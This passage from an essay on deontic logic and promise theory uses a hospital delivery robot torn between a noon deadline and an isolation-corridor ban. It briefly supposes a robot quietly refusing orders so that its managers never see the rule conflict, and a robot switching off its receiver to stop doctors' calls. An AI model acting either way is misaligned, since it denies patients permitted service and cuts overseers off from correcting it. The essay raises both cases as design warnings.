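This commitment can produce a version of the pragmatic oddity. Under Singh's monotonicity postulate, the original commitment to deliver if h holds also applies if h ∧ v holds. His conjunction postulate then combines it with the commitment to send a notice, giving C(Robot, Nurse, h ∧ v, d ∧ n). If the delivery is already late, the robot is then committed both to delivering on time and to sending a lateness notice. An engineer can prevent this by not extending a commitment to conditions that make it impossible to fulfil.

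### The missed delivery as a broken promise

A broken promise lowers the nurse's trust in the robot, but it does not necessarily give the robot a duty to make amends. Bergstra and Burgess accept that a promise may create an obligation, but their definition is loose enough that the obligation can be empty.

Their definition of a broken promise is also demanding, since the promise must have failed, with no chance of being kept later, from every reasonable perspective an agent in its scope might have. If the robot's clock and the nurse's disagree about whether it arrived by noon, the promise is not clearly broken, and a follow-up triggered by a broken promise might never start. It would be better for the robot to promise to send a notice if the ward clock reaches noon before it arrives.

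Lower trust helps the nurse, who may send a porter at 11:40 next time instead of waiting, but it doesn't help the patient who needs the medicine today. The robot can make a new promise to arrive at 12:20 so that the nurse can plan, but promise theory doesn't require it to.

A reparation chain is therefore the most direct way to specify what the robot should do next, because the robot's software can work out the next step from the accepted order and the time. A commitment can do the same if the engineer has written the follow-up, and it also identifies who may waive the notice. A new promise has an advantage when nobody planned for the delay, because the robot can offer whatever it can now do and the nurse can compare that with sending a porter. The engineer can make this offer a link in the chain to ensure that the nurse receives it.

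All of these arrangements fail if the robot loses its network connection, but the duty that follows a breach needn't fall on the agent that committed it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a car whose doors ought to be closed, and whose warning light ought to come on if they are open. Likewise, the ward could have its own alarm that sounds at 12:05 if neither the medicine nor a message has arrived.

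## Handling conflicts and exceptions

A ward alarm deals with a delivery that is already late, but at 11:40 the robot can still choose what to do. Suppose the cleaning machine has broken down and will stay where it is until 12:30. The robot can now deliver by noon only through the isolation corridor, which the hospital forbids it to enter. This is a conflict, a situation in which an agent cannot meet all the requirements that apply to it.

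### From a conflict to a contradiction

The two requirements are Od (deliver by noon) and O¬c (stay out of the corridor). Standard deontic logic (SDL) accepts them together, even if the engineer adds the fact that the usual route is blocked, because in the acceptable worlds the cleaning machine is out of the way. The trouble starts when the engineer treats the blockage as fixed, so that in every acceptable world an on-time delivery goes through the corridor:

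1. Od and O¬c are the hospital's requirements.
2. O(d → c) holds because the blockage is fixed.
3. Oc follows from Od and line 2, by distribution.
4. Oc contradicts O¬c, by the no-conflicts principle.

Leaving out line 2 keeps the specification consistent, but then it describes a hospital in which the machine has moved.

Dropping the no-conflicts principle from SDL allows Oc and O¬c to both hold, but a single such dilemma still makes everything obligatory, as Ava Thomas Wright shows in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*. SDL's remaining rules combine the two obligations into O(c ∧ ¬c). Let s stand for "the robot drives into the lift shaft". Anything follows from a contradiction, so c ∧ ¬c implies s. Whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so the robot ought to drive into the lift shaft.

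Each step in this derivation uses a principle that logicians have tried to give up. In paraconsistent logics, not everything follows from a contradiction, but most of these logics also lose ordinary inferences. For example, if the robot ought to use the lift or the ramp, and ought not to use the ramp, an engineer wants to conclude that it ought to use the lift, but in most of these logics that doesn't follow.

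Another proposal is to combine two obligations only if an agent could meet both. Wright lists it among the repairs that prevent the explosion of obligations, but it doesn't work by itself. From Oc, the inference behind Ross's paradox gives O(c ∨ s), "the robot ought to be in the corridor or drive into the lift shaft". The robot could meet both that obligation and O¬c by driving into the shaft, so the logic combines them and s is obligatory again. Wright's stricter versions block this derivation. One combines obligations only if meeting both is permissible, and another draws consequences from an obligation only if what it requires is permissible.

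Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) take a simpler approach in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). They attach obligations and prohibitions only to single statements, never to combinations made with "and" or "or". The same act can then be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction, and ordinary propositional logic is enough for the reasoning. But this means the hospital can't state an obligation to use either the lift or the ramp.

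All these repairs keep the robot's software from drawing absurd conclusions, but the robot still has both obligations, with no guidance about the corridor. It needs a way to set one of them aside.

### Prioritised defaults

A default is a rule that applies unless something more specific or more important overrides it. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* uses an example from Plato's *Republic*, in which people ought to return what they have borrowed, but perhaps not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. Raymond Reiter developed default logic for reasoning with such rules, and Horty adapted it to reasons and obligations. The central notion is an extension, which a review of Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains as a set of conclusions reached by applying as many of the default rules as possible without contradiction. An extension contains nothing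 that the rules and the facts don't support.

The hospital's two defaults are:

- D1: if the robot has accepted an order, it delivers by noon.
- D2: the robot stays out of the isolation corridor.

With the route blocked, there are two extensions, one in which the robot delivers through the corridor and one in which it stays out and is late. Horty adds a ranking, so that a higher-ranked rule overrides a lower-ranked one when both apply and their conclusions are incompatible. If the hospital ranks D2 above D1, only the second extension remains, so the robot ought to stay out.

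The hospital can add D3, "if the patient will die without the medicine, the robot delivers by noon", and rank it above D2. Once someone tells the robot that the patient will die without the medicine, D3 overrides D2, and the robot ought to go through the corridor. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic when a new fact can reverse a conclusion in this way. In SDL, by contrast, learning a new fact never removes an obligation.

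Horty also allows a rule that removes another rule from consideration. The hospital could use one to suspend the corridor rule (D2) in emergencies instead of outranking it. The two methods give the same result at 11:40, but not if a staff lift becomes free at 11:45 and the robot can deliver on time without entering the corridor. If D3 only outranks D2, the two rules no longer clash and the robot ought to take the lift. If the hospital has suspended D2, the rules give the robot no reason to prefer the lift to the corridor. Outranking therefore seems the safer way to write this exception.

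### Defeasible deontic logic

Governatori and colleagues used defeasible deontic logic for their reparation chains. A specification in this logic consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation, which lists which rules override which others. The software derives an obligation if a rule supporting it applies, and if every rule supporting the opposite either doesn't apply or is overridden by a superior rule that applies.

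The facts are that the robot has accepted an order and that the usual route is blocked. The rules are:

- R1: order ⇒ Od
- R2: ⇒ O¬c
- R3: order, blocked ⇒ Oc

R2 has no condition, so it always applies. R3 is needed because the basic logic checks for directly opposite conclusions, and "deliver by noon" is not the opposite of "stay out of the corridor".

Without a superiority relation, R2 and R3 cancel each other out, so the robot has no obligation to enter the corridor and none to stay out. But no rule opposes R1, so the robot still ought to deliver. This is dangerous if the software treats whatever isn't prohibited as permitted. The robot is then permitted to enter the corridor even though neither rule prevailed, and its obligation to deliver gives it a reason to.

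If the hospital makes R2 superior to R3, the ban returns. The robot keeps its obligation to deliver but will fail to meet it. This is useful because the breach at noon triggers the lateness notice in the reparation chain. With Horty's ranking, the corridor rule removes the obligation to deliver, so a follow-up that depends on a breach would never start.

For the dying patient, the hospital adds R4, "order, blocked, dying ⇒ Oc", and makes it superior to R2. It could instead use a defeater, a rule that blocks a conclusion without supporting the opposite one. The ban would then lapse in an emergency, but the robot would have no duty to enter. This suits a hospital that wants a doctor to give the order.

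### Constrained input/output logic

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000. It treats norms as rules that turn facts into requirements, and not as sentences that are true or false. The hospital's norms are pairs:

- (order, d)
- (anything, ¬c)

The engineer supplies the facts as input, and every norm whose condition follows from them contributes to the output. In the unconstrained version, the robot's output contains both d and ¬c. The constrained version, from 2001, checks the output against a constraint, here that an on-time delivery requires the corridor. The full output fails this check, so the logic finds the largest sets of norms whose output passes. There are two, one containing only the delivery norm and the other only the corridor norm.

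The original system has no ranking, although later versions add one. Without a ranking, the exception naturally goes in the condition of the corridor norm, which becomes (the patient is not dying, ¬c). But a norm contributes to the output only if its condition follows from the input, so the ban doesn't apply when the robot has no information about the patient. In the other two methods, the exception applies only when the robot has been told of an emergency. An engineer using input/output logic should therefore supply "not dying" as an input unless someone has reported otherwise, or use a version with rankings.

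### Cautious and bold reasoning

Without a ranking, prioritised defaults and constrained input/output logic both leave the robot with two acceptable sets of conclusions. Cautious reasoning accepts only what belongs to both sets, while bold reasoning accepts one of the sets. (Logicians usually say "skeptical" and "credulous".)

The cautious answer still forbids the robot to enter the corridor and arrive late anyway. One set contains "the robot delivers by noon" and the other contains "the robot stays out of the corridor", so both contain "the robot delivers by noon or stays out of the corridor". At 11:58, with five minutes' driving left, the robot can't deliver on time, so it ought to stay out. At 11:40, it may take either course. Defeasible deontic logic doesn't yield this prohibition, because the opposing rules cancel out before the software can compare the alternatives.

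Wright argues for bold reasoning with an example from the Argentine legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón. One statute requires courts to punish anyone who kills intentionally, and another forbids punishing minors. When a minor has killed someone, a court that reasons cautiously can conclude only that the killer is a minor. It must still either punish her or let her go, and Wright thinks it would be wrong to do either without a ruling. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* also favours bold reasoning about norms, arguing that caution would exclude viable obligations too early.

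In *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, a bold reasoner accepts any conclusion that belongs to at least one extension. It would therefore accept both "deliver by noon" and "stay out of the corridor", and a robot that acted on every such conclusion would face the same conflict again. A machine needs Wright's version, in which the reasoner must select exactly one set.

Bold reasoning doesn't determine which set to select, so two robots with identical software could meet the same blocked route and do opposite things. Unlike the court, the robot can wait a few minutes while it calls someone. It therefore makes sense to treat an unresolved conflict as a reason to call a person, and to specify which rule the robot follows until that person answers, although specifying that rule already sets a priority.

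### Who sets the priorities?

Sometimes a ranking can be inferred from the rules themselves, because one is an exception to another. For example, the rule that diners eat asparagus with their fingers overrides the general rule against eating with fingers because it is more specific.

Ranking worlds from best to worst, as in Hansson's logic of conditional obligation, handles such exceptions badly. Suppose the robot ought to stay out of the isolation corridor, but ought to enter it if a doctor calls. Then the robot stays out in all the best worlds, but enters in all the best worlds where a doctor calls. It follows that no doctor calls in any of the best worlds overall, and so that doctors ought not to call. A robot that tried to prevent calls for this reason might switch off its receiver.

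Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. To avoid it, he ranks worlds separately by how normal and how good they are, so a doctor's call can be unusual without being bad. In the ranking by goodness, a world doesn't count as violating the general rule if the robot follows a more specific rule that overrides it. A world where a doctor calls and the robot enters is therefore as good as one where nobody calls and the robot stays out. An earlier proposal by James Delgrande avoided the fallacy only by losing the general obligation to stay out, which makes it hard to check whether the robot has complied.

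Under Parent's definition, one rule overrides a more general one if the two require incompatible things, the overriding rule's condition is more specific, and that condition can hold while the general rule is obeyed. The last requirement separates exceptions from rules about what to do after a breach. "If a doctor calls, enter" can override the ban on entering the corridor, because a doctor can call while the robot is outside. "If you are in the corridor, move slowly" can't override it, because a robot in the corridor has already broken the ban.

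Specificity gives the wrong answer for the noon delivery, however. The delivery rule applies only when the robot has accepted an order, whereas the corridor rule always applies, so the delivery rule is more specific. If the engineer records as a hard fact that an on-time delivery requires the corridor, all three conditions hold and the delivery rule overrides the ban, whether or not the patient is in danger. Safety rules often have no conditions because their authors want them to apply everywhere. Ranking by specificity puts these rules at the bottom, so the hospital needs to rank them explicitly.

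Engineers can also give each norm a weight and have the agent minimise the total weight of its violations, as Engesser and Ciabattoni propose. Suppose a late delivery has a weight of 1 and entering the corridor a weight of 2. A robot carrying one noon delivery would wait outside, but a robot carrying three would enter, because three late deliveries have a total weight of 3. The hospital has to decide whether several minor violations should be able to outweigh a major one, which a strict ranking never allows.

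Weights also matter when the agent doesn't know which obligations apply. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's example, an autonomous car ought to move right for an emergency vehicle, with a weight of 1, and ought not to move right if a cyclist is there, with a weight of 2. The car doesn't know whether there is a cyclist, so it assumes the worst about each option and stays where it is. That decision is reasonable, even though it is wrong if the lane is clear.

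The same assumption is less reasonable in the hospital. Suppose the engineer adds a norm, with a weight of 5, that the robot delivers by noon if the patient is dying. If the robot has no information about the patient, waiting could violate both delivery norms, for a total penalty of 6, while entering the corridor has a penalty of only 2. The robot would use the corridor for every delayed order unless someone had told it that the patient was not dying.

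Engesser and Ciabattoni solve this by writing the conditions in terms of what the agent believes. The car moves right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it can't rule one out. These conditions exclude each other, so the norms need no weights. For the robot, the corresponding rule would lift the ban only if the robot believes the patient is dying. The engineer has to decide for each rule what should happen when the robot doesn't know.

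With any of these methods, a programmer can decide, perhaps without noticing, how the hospital weighs one patient's life against the safety of an isolation ward. Horty's theory can be used to record who has that authority, because it allows defaults about the ranking itself. For example, the infection-control team's ranking could apply unless the senior doctor on duty orders otherwise. The specification then includes both the ranking and who may change it.

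### Conflicts as faults in the law

Wright thinks that a conflict between enforceable laws should lead someone with authority to amend the laws, and that logics designed to tolerate conflicts therefore miss the point of detecting them. Wright bases this on Immanuel Kant, who argued that duties can't conflict because a duty makes an action necessary, and two opposed actions can't both be necessary. This seems false as a description of actual law. For example, one law might require drivers to stop at stop signs while another forbids stopping in front of military bases, and a local agency might then put up a stop sign in front of a base. Wright therefore reads Kant's claim as a demand that legislators make the laws they enforce consistent.

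In his political philosophy, Kant held that when people disagree about their rights, nobody's private judgement has authority over anyone else, so a legitimate public authority has to decide. On this view, a machine that settles a conflict by its own moral judgement does wrong even if it judges well.

Wright implements the idea in answer set programming. Each legal rule carries a slot for an unstated qualification. For two conflicting rules there are four combinations:

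- If neither rule has a qualification, the result is contradictory and the program discards it.
- If both have one, the case has no ruling, and the program discards that result too.
- The remaining two combinations qualify one rule each, and somebody has to choose between them.

In one of Wright's examples, a person who has tried to retreat shoots an attacker dead. A rule against murder forbids the shooting and a rule on self-defence permits it, so the program returns two answers. Criminal law settled this conflict long ago in favour of self-defence. Once the programmer writes that exception into the murder rule, the program returns one answer. The murder rule still has an open slot for further exceptions, because a later case, such as one involving insanity, can expose another conflict.

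In the hospital example, the program would return "the delivery rule does not apply when the only route is the isolation corridor" and "the corridor rule does not apply when a delivery is due". The managers would probably choose the first for ordinary deliveries and write an exception to the corridor rule for dying patients. Both decisions would then be visible in the rulebook, which is an improvement on a table of weights.

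The proposal works best before the robot goes into service. An engineer could run the rulebook against thousands of simulated situations and send the managers every case with more than one answer. Each rule that can take a qualification doubles the number of combinations to check, so ten such rules give 1,024, which a computer can still check easily. But as in the stop sign example, conflicts can arise from events that no legislator foresaw. If one arises at 11:40, no court is available to settle it. Wright's program requires that one answer be selected but doesn't specify who selects it, and if the robot does, it exercises the kind of private judgement that Kant ruled out. The hospital still needs a fallback ranking for conflicts that its managers haven't considered.

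### Rescue vehicles in hazard zones

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) measured the downsides of such rankings in a simulation that compared five designs for a rescue vehicle on 1,000 random maps. Each map had five victims and several hazard zones. The user assigned one of the victims to the vehicle, and a norm forbade it to enter the hazard zones. The vehicle had to reach a victim within 45 units of time.

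One design ignored the ban on entering hazard zones and headed straight for the assigned victim. Another, which the paper calls deontic, avoided the zones. When crossing a hazard took no extra time, the first design rescued the assigned victim on every map, and the ban reduced the deontic design's rate to 81.1%. When each step into a hazard took six units of time instead of one, the deontic design rescued the victim more often, on 81.3% of maps against 72.6%, because its detours were often quicker. None of the five designs made an exception to the ban only when a victim would otherwise die, which is the rule the hospital would most want to test.

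Two of the designs obeyed the ban and could also detour to rescue other victims. One did so whenever this improved its overall score, and it rescued the assigned victim on only 50.7% of maps when hazards added no extra time. The other, called dutiful, first checked that it could still reach the assigned victim in time. It succeeded on 81.1% of maps and also rescued more victims in total, an average of 1.54 compared with 1.36. The check probably accounts for much of the difference, but the dutiful design was also limited to one extra rescue per mission, unlike the other, so Muñoz-Avila and colleagues can't attribute the whole gain to the check.

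A hospital robot could make the same check before it accepts another order. This would prevent conflicts caused by accepting too many orders, but it wouldn't help if a machine breaks down later.

### Can promises be inconsistent?

Bergstra and Burgess claim that "obligations can be inconsistent, but promises cannot." They qualify this for promises by different agents, which can't be inconsistent if each agent has overriding control over what it promises. If two such promises clash, at least one agent lacked the control it was supposed to have, and observers should trust one or both agents less.

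With this qualification, the claim is close to true by definition. Suppose the robot promises to reach the ward by noon, and the cleaning machine promises to stay in the passage until 12:30. The promises clash, so Bergstra and Burgess would conclude that the robot never had overriding control over its arrival. They would be right, but almost nothing in a hospital is under one agent's overriding control, so the claim applies better to a promise to keep the motor off than to a promise to deliver medicine.

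Conflicts between promises made by the same agent are harder to handle. When the robot arrived at the hospital, it promised the infection-control team that it would stay out of the isolation corridor. This morning it promised the nurse a delivery by noon. At 11:40 it can't keep both promises. Under Bergstra and Burgess's rule about incompatible promises, the later promise to deliver has withdrawn the earlier one to stay out of the corridor. Safety promises usually come first, so under this rule any later routine order that conflicts with one overrides it.

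Bergstra and Burgess could reply that the two promises were compatible when the robot made them, and that the cleaning machine's breakdown doesn't withdraw either one. But then both promises still stand and the robot can't keep both, which is the inconsistency they deny. Going by date also doesn't help if the robot makes two incompatible promises in the same message.

Even where the withdrawal rule restores consistency, it isn't a special advantage of promises. If a hospital decided that each new order cancels any earlier order that conflicts with it, its obligations would be consistent in the same sense. Lawyers have long used a similar principle that a later law prevails over an earlier one. In promise theory, each observer judges whether a promise has been withdrawn, so the infection-control team might believe that the robot's promise to stay out still holds while the nurse believes it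 has lapsed.

### Commitments to different creditors

Singh's consistency postulate doesn't rule out clashes between commitments to different creditors, so the robot can have both of these, where h is the pharmacy's handover:

- C(Robot, Nurse, h, d)
- C(Robot, Infection-control team, true, ¬c)

Günay and Yolum, in *Engineering Conflict-Free Multiagent Systems*, define a test for conflicts between commitments that applies even when the creditors differ. Two commitments with the same debtor conflict if their antecedents can both be true but their consequents can't. In their example, a conference programme committee member commits to reviewing every assigned paper and to not reviewing papers by colleagues. These commitments conflict because the chair might assign a colleague's paper. The repair is to narrow the antecedents, so that the member commits to reviewing assigned papers not written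 by colleagues.

Sometimes two commitments conflict and neither overrides the other. For example, whoever assigns reviewers to papers has to see the authors' names, but committee members commit not to see them. Günay and Yolum conclude that the same agent should not hold both roles in such cases. A hospital might likewise decide that the robot that cleans its isolation ward should not also carry medicines to other wards.

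The test detects the robot's conflict only if the engineer has recorded that an on-time delivery requires the corridor, which is true only while the usual route is blocked. After finding the conflict, the engineer could narrow the first commitment so that the robot owes the delivery only if a permitted route is open. This removes the conflict but leaves the nurse worse off, because the robot now owes her nothing if a blockage makes it late. She can at least see the condition in advance and keep a reserve dose.

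### What one agent gains by holding both requirements

A robot that has promised or committed itself to both requirements can check a new request against them before agreeing to it. At 11:40 it can ask the nurse to release it, or ask the infection-control team for permission to enter the corridor, and no one first has to work out where the two rules came from. The robot can't do this with a rule that exists only in the team's handbook.

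The robot still needs a ranking for when neither the nurse nor the team answers. If the hospital hasn't set one, the robot will follow whatever ranking its supplier's engineers built in, or the order in which it made the promises. Handling the conflict inside the robot can also hide it from the managers. If the robot quietly declines every delivery that might require the corridor, it never breaks a promise, and the managers may not learn that their rules conflict until a patient goes without medicine. The specification should therefore require the robot to report each conflict it finds, including those it avoids by refusing an order.

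## Whether promises can replace obligations, or obligations promises

The robot can compare the noon delivery with the corridor rule more easily if its specification states both as promises or both as obligations. But either translation might lose something the hospital needs. If the corridor rule becomes a promise, it might not protect people who were never promised anything, and if the promise to the nurse becomes an obligation, the nurse might not be able to cancel the delivery.

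### Promises as acts that create obligations

Many philosophers define a promise as an act by which somebody takes on an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such obligations are peculiar, because people choose whether to take them on and owe them only to those they promised. By contrast, everyone has a duty to everyone else not to harm them. The difficulty with defining promises this way is explaining how a few words can create an obligation.

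Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tried to do it in five steps:

1. Jones tells Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised Smith the money.
3. So he has taken on an obligation to pay.
4. So he has that obligation.
5. So he ought to pay.

Searle's derivation begins with only a report of what Jones said and ends with a conclusion about what he ought to do. According to *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation* (Tsohatzidis, 2020), Searle wanted to refute the doctrine, usually traced to David Hume, that nobody can deduce an evaluative conclusion from purely descriptive premises.

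Grünberg lists the extra premises that the argument needs, including that every promise is an act of placing oneself under an obligation and that other things are equal. Searle grants that judging whether other things are equal often involves values. *Facts, Promising and Obligation* (1975) accepts that a promise implies some obligation but denies that facts alone can settle whether somebody has promised. For example, if the robot sent its message because a thief had threatened a technician, someone has to judge whether the message counts as a promise.

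Even if the argument works, its conclusion may be modest. *The Varieties of Normativity* calls Searle's "ought" humble and very different from the one that moral philosophers have studied. Pigden describes the conclusion credited to Searle as evaluative but perhaps not moral. A humble "ought" is enough for most of a hospital's purposes, since the hospital mainly needs to know what the robot owes under the hospital's own conventions. But a humble "ought" doesn't explain why anyone should respect those conventions.

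Hume explained promising as a useful human invention. In his account, people cooperate better when they can bind themselves with a form of words, and they come to disapprove of promise-breaking out of sympathy with the public interest. John Rawls based the obligation to keep promises on fairness instead, arguing that people who benefit from the practice should follow its rules. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, contrasts both kinds of practice view with the view that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints.

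Scanlon's main objection to practice views is that they identify the wrong victim. If the robot's only fault is breaking the rules of a practice, everyone who takes part in it has the same complaint as the nurse. A defender could reply that the rules themselves give the complaint to the promisee, just as they give her the power to release the promiser. This reply works for the hospital's procedures, but it makes whether the robot wronged the nurse depend on how somebody happened to write the rules.

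Scanlon also argues that the same wrong can occur without any practice of promising. Kurji (2012) retells his example in *An Update Semantics for Promises and Other Obligation-Creating Speech Acts*. A man stranded in an unfamiliar land throws his spear at a deer, misses, and loses the spear across a river. A stranger's boomerang then lands beside him. He uses gestures to convince the stranger that he will return the boomerang if the stranger returns the spear. The stranger returns it, and the man walks off with the spear, leaving the boomerang where it fell. Kurji replies that this may be deception but isn't a broken promise, since not every betrayal of trust is one. That seems right if the man's gestures only conveyed what he intended to do.

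In Scanlon's own view, the obligation comes from leading someone to expect an action and rely on it. This explains why the nurse in particular has a complaint, but it has trouble with cases where the expectation disappears. In an example Kurji takes from the philosopher R. S. Downie, someone promises to mow an elderly neighbour's lawn, and by evening the neighbour has forgotten. Most people would say the promise still holds. A simple expectation view also favours unreliable promisers. If a robot is late so often that the ward always sends a porter as well, nobody relies on its messages, and it would seem to owe the ward nothing.

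Basing obligations on expectations also risks circularity. The nurse has reason to expect the delivery partly because the robot has an obligation to make it, so her expectation can't be the whole source of that obligation. Kurji proposes a hybrid in which conventions govern how people create expectations and the expectations give promises their moral force. For forgotten promises, however, he relies on the convention, which reduces the role of expectations in his account.

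According to Shiffrin, both sides agree that custom determines which words, gestures or silences create a commitment. They disagree about whether the underlying moral relation also comes from custom. Whichever side is right, a hospital therefore has to decide which of the robot's messages count as promises.

All of these accounts allow a promise to be more than the obligation it creates. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah observed that people sometimes promise things they already owe. For example, a supplier might promise the infection-control team that its robot will stay out of the corridor, which the robot already has to avoid. The required behaviour stays the same, but the team now knows that the supplier has accepted the rule, a fact that the formula O¬c doesn't express.

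### The case for starting with promises

Bergstra and Burgess argue that most promises can be explained without obligation. They make an exception for a witness who promises to tell the truth in court. Their arguments are based on real features of promises, but there is a good reply to each argument.

The first is that agents make promises voluntarily, whereas the idea of a voluntary obligation is almost irrational. But people take on obligations voluntarily whenever they borrow money or accept a job. They choose to enter the arrangement, but can't then choose whether its terms apply. And if a supplier wrote all of a robot's messages, the robot makes promises voluntarily only in the sense that no outside agent is operating it.

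The argument that promises are local, because each agent can sort out its own promises, holds when an agent makes a promise but not afterwards. *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* describes a promise as splitting into fragments, one for each agent that knows about it. These fragments can fade at different rates as agents forget, so the nurse may still remember a promise that the robot has deleted. An engineer can also make obligations local by copying all the hospital's rules into the robot, so promises' advantage here depends largely on good record-keeping.

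Another argument is that a promise is an event in space and time and an obligation isn't, but this compares the act of promising with the state of being obliged. The act that creates an obligation is also an event. The managers' decision to issue the corridor rule, for example, has a date and an author. Bergstra and Burgess themselves note that "promise" can mean either the act or its result, and Castañeda held that promising is the same type of act as enacting a law.

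Deceptive promises have been used to argue that a promise can exist without an obligation. On this account, a deceiver announces one intention while privately holding an incompatible one. But someone who borrows money with no intention of repaying it still owes the money. Liberman's (2020) explanation is that publicly expressing a state of mind, such as a resolution to act, subjects the speaker to the commitments that normally go with it, whether or not the speaker is really in that state. This is useful when the speaker is a machine, because a nurse can hold somebody to a robot's message without finding out whether the robot has a mind.

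Finally, people make promises about the past, such as "I promise that the cat got fed", and nobody can have an obligation to change the past. Kurji replies that English uses one word for two acts. Dutch speakers use *beloven* for a promise to do something and *verzekeren*, roughly "assure", for a claim about a fact. If the robot reports that the medicine stayed cold throughout the journey, it gives an assurance. The supplier may have an obligation to ensure such reports are accurate, or to replace the medicine if they are wrong, but that is different from an obligation to have kept it cold.

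Bergstra and Burgess also cite an anthropological report that promising doesn't exist in some communities because people there don't regard promises as binding. They instead take this as evidence that a community can have promises without obligations. In doing so, they assume that an announcement can be a promise without being binding, which is the point in dispute.

Their argument from prediction is stronger. They conclude that a law-giver who wants compliance should obtain a promise, because the strength of an obligation is little help in predicting what an agent will do, whereas observers can raise or lower their expectations of a promiser with experience. This is sensible advice, although a hospital can also record how often robots obey its rules and adjust its expectations to match.

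### Is issuing a rule a kind of promise?

On Bergstra and Burgess's account, a hospital that obliges robots to stay out of a corridor in effect promises to treat any robot that enters it as having broken a promise.

This describes how a hospital might enforce a rule, but it would fit an extortionist just as well. *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* lists among its impositions a demand for 50 bitcoins, backed by a threat to attack the victim's websites for two weeks. The extortionist could promise to act as if the victim had agreed to pay, but the victim would still owe nothing, because the extortionist has no authority to impose the debt. Langton (2015), in *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act*, argues that promises and orders can both create norms, but only under certain conditions, including authority.

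Bergstra and Burgess's 2014 paper has a more detailed reduction. A client agrees to use two one-hour sessions of a service and to pay afterwards. They argue that the promises exchanged beforehand don't yet oblige the client to pay. That obligation arises when the client has used the sessions, and it amounts to three promises by the provider:

- If the client pays, the provider will send no more requests for payment.
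- If the client doesn't pay, the provider will ask again and add its costs and a penalty.
- If the client still doesn't pay, the provider will sell the debt to someone who will try to collect it.

They see no point in looking for a deeper sense of obligation than this. But the three promises only describe what the provider will do. The provider could make the same promises to a stranger who had never used the service, and the stranger wouldn't owe anything. And if the provider lost its records and never sent a bill, the client would still owe the money.

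Bergstra and Burgess don't extend this treatment to every obligation. They call the witness's obligation to tell the truth irreducible, meaning that no pattern of promises captures it. They add that even this obligation arises from a promise, which suggests to them that promises still come first. But a promise can come before an obligation in time without being the more basic notion. For example, a couple exchange vows before they are married, but nobody could explain what the vows do without mentioning marriage.

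### Obligations as kinds of commitment

In his 1999 paper, Singh defines several normative concepts as commitments within a group. The group can itself be the creditor.

| Concept | Singh's definition | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | A commitment that at least one agent represents explicitly | The robot's commitment to the nurse |
| Ought | A commitment to the group that the debtor cannot cancel | Staying out of the isolation corridor |
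| Taboo | An unspoken commitment by every member not to do something, which nobody can cancel or waive | Never blocking an emergency exit |
| Convention | An unspoken commitment to the group that leads to further commitments | Replying to anyone who sends a message |

Singh says that "obligation" can mean something close to a pledge or to an ought, so he doesn't define it separately. His scheme handles the corridor rule better than promise theory does. A robot that arrived this morning can acquire the commitment by joining the hospital's group of agents, without sending anyone a message. The robot can't cancel the commitment, but the hospital can release the robot from it in an emergency.

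The scheme does this by defining "commitment" very broadly. Singh's later essay distinguishes commitments from obligations partly because commitments arise from the debtor's own communications, and a commitment that comes with membership doesn't arise that way. The definitions therefore give engineers a single format for many requirements, but they don't show that obligations are promises.

Obligations defined through commitments also depend on which groups count. Singh objects to the traditional "ought", which isn't relative to any group, but he shows how to define it: an agent ought to do something if it belongs to some group to which it has an uncancellable commitment to do it. Under this definition, a member of a gang of thieves could have an unqualified duty to steal. Singh's own version says only that the thief ought to steal relative to the gang, which is more accurate. But the engineer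 must still decide that the robot should follow the hospital's commitments and ignore the gang's.

### Bystanders, wrongful promises and threats

Suppose a visitor steps out of a lift in front of the robot. Nobody has promised the visitor anything, but the robot ought to brake. If it ought to brake only because its supplier had promised the hospital that it would drive safely, the hospital could release the supplier from that promise and the visitor would have no protection.

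In promise theory, the supplier could promise safe driving to everyone in the building, including people who don't know about the promise. But the supplier could withdraw the promise, and the duty not to run people over shouldn't end if it does. Under Singh's definition of "ought", the robot couldn't cancel its duty to brake. But it would owe that duty to the group, which can waive it and may not include the visitor. A plain prohibition on hitting people works better here because it doesn't need a promisee, a creditor or an agreement.

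Promises to do wrong are a problem for the opposite view, that every promise creates an obligation. If a technician makes the robot promise a thief that it will leave the drug store open, it would be absurd to conclude that the robot ought to do so. Searle can appeal to his condition that other things are equal. Promise theory has an easier answer, because in promise theory the promise never created a duty. But promise theory measures reliability by kept promises, so a robot that keeps its word to the thief improves its record, and an observer who sees only the record will trust it more.

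Lin describes a less obvious problem in *Promising to Do Wrong*. If a promise adds a reason to act, an agent can make the less important of two duties outweigh the other by promising to fulfil it. Suppose an urgent delivery has a weight of 10, a routine one has 7, and a promise adds 4. Promising the routine delivery raises its weight to 11, so the robot can leave the urgent patient waiting while doing everything its weights require. An engineer who gives promises a weight therefore needs to stop the robot, and anyone who can get it to make promises, from using them to reorder patients. One way is to check each new promise against existing duties before the robot makes it.

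A promise made under threat may not be a promise at all. In an example Kurji discusses, a highwayman makes a traveller promise to bring ten times as much money the following week. Hume held that a promise made under duress isn't valid. Adam Smith, whom Kurji treats as an early defender of the expectation view, thought the traveller might still incur some dishonour by breaking the promise. The highwayman may, after all, sincerely expect the money.

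In promise theory, the traveller's words count as a promise if they publish an intention, whatever produced them. This fits badly with the argument that promises are better than obligations because they are voluntary. If a thief traps the robot in a lift until a technician makes it promise to deliver drugs to the thief, the hospital will want to treat that promise as void. That requires rules about who may make the robot promise things, and under what conditions. Those rules can't depend on the promise whose validity they decide.

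### When the manufacturer writes the promise

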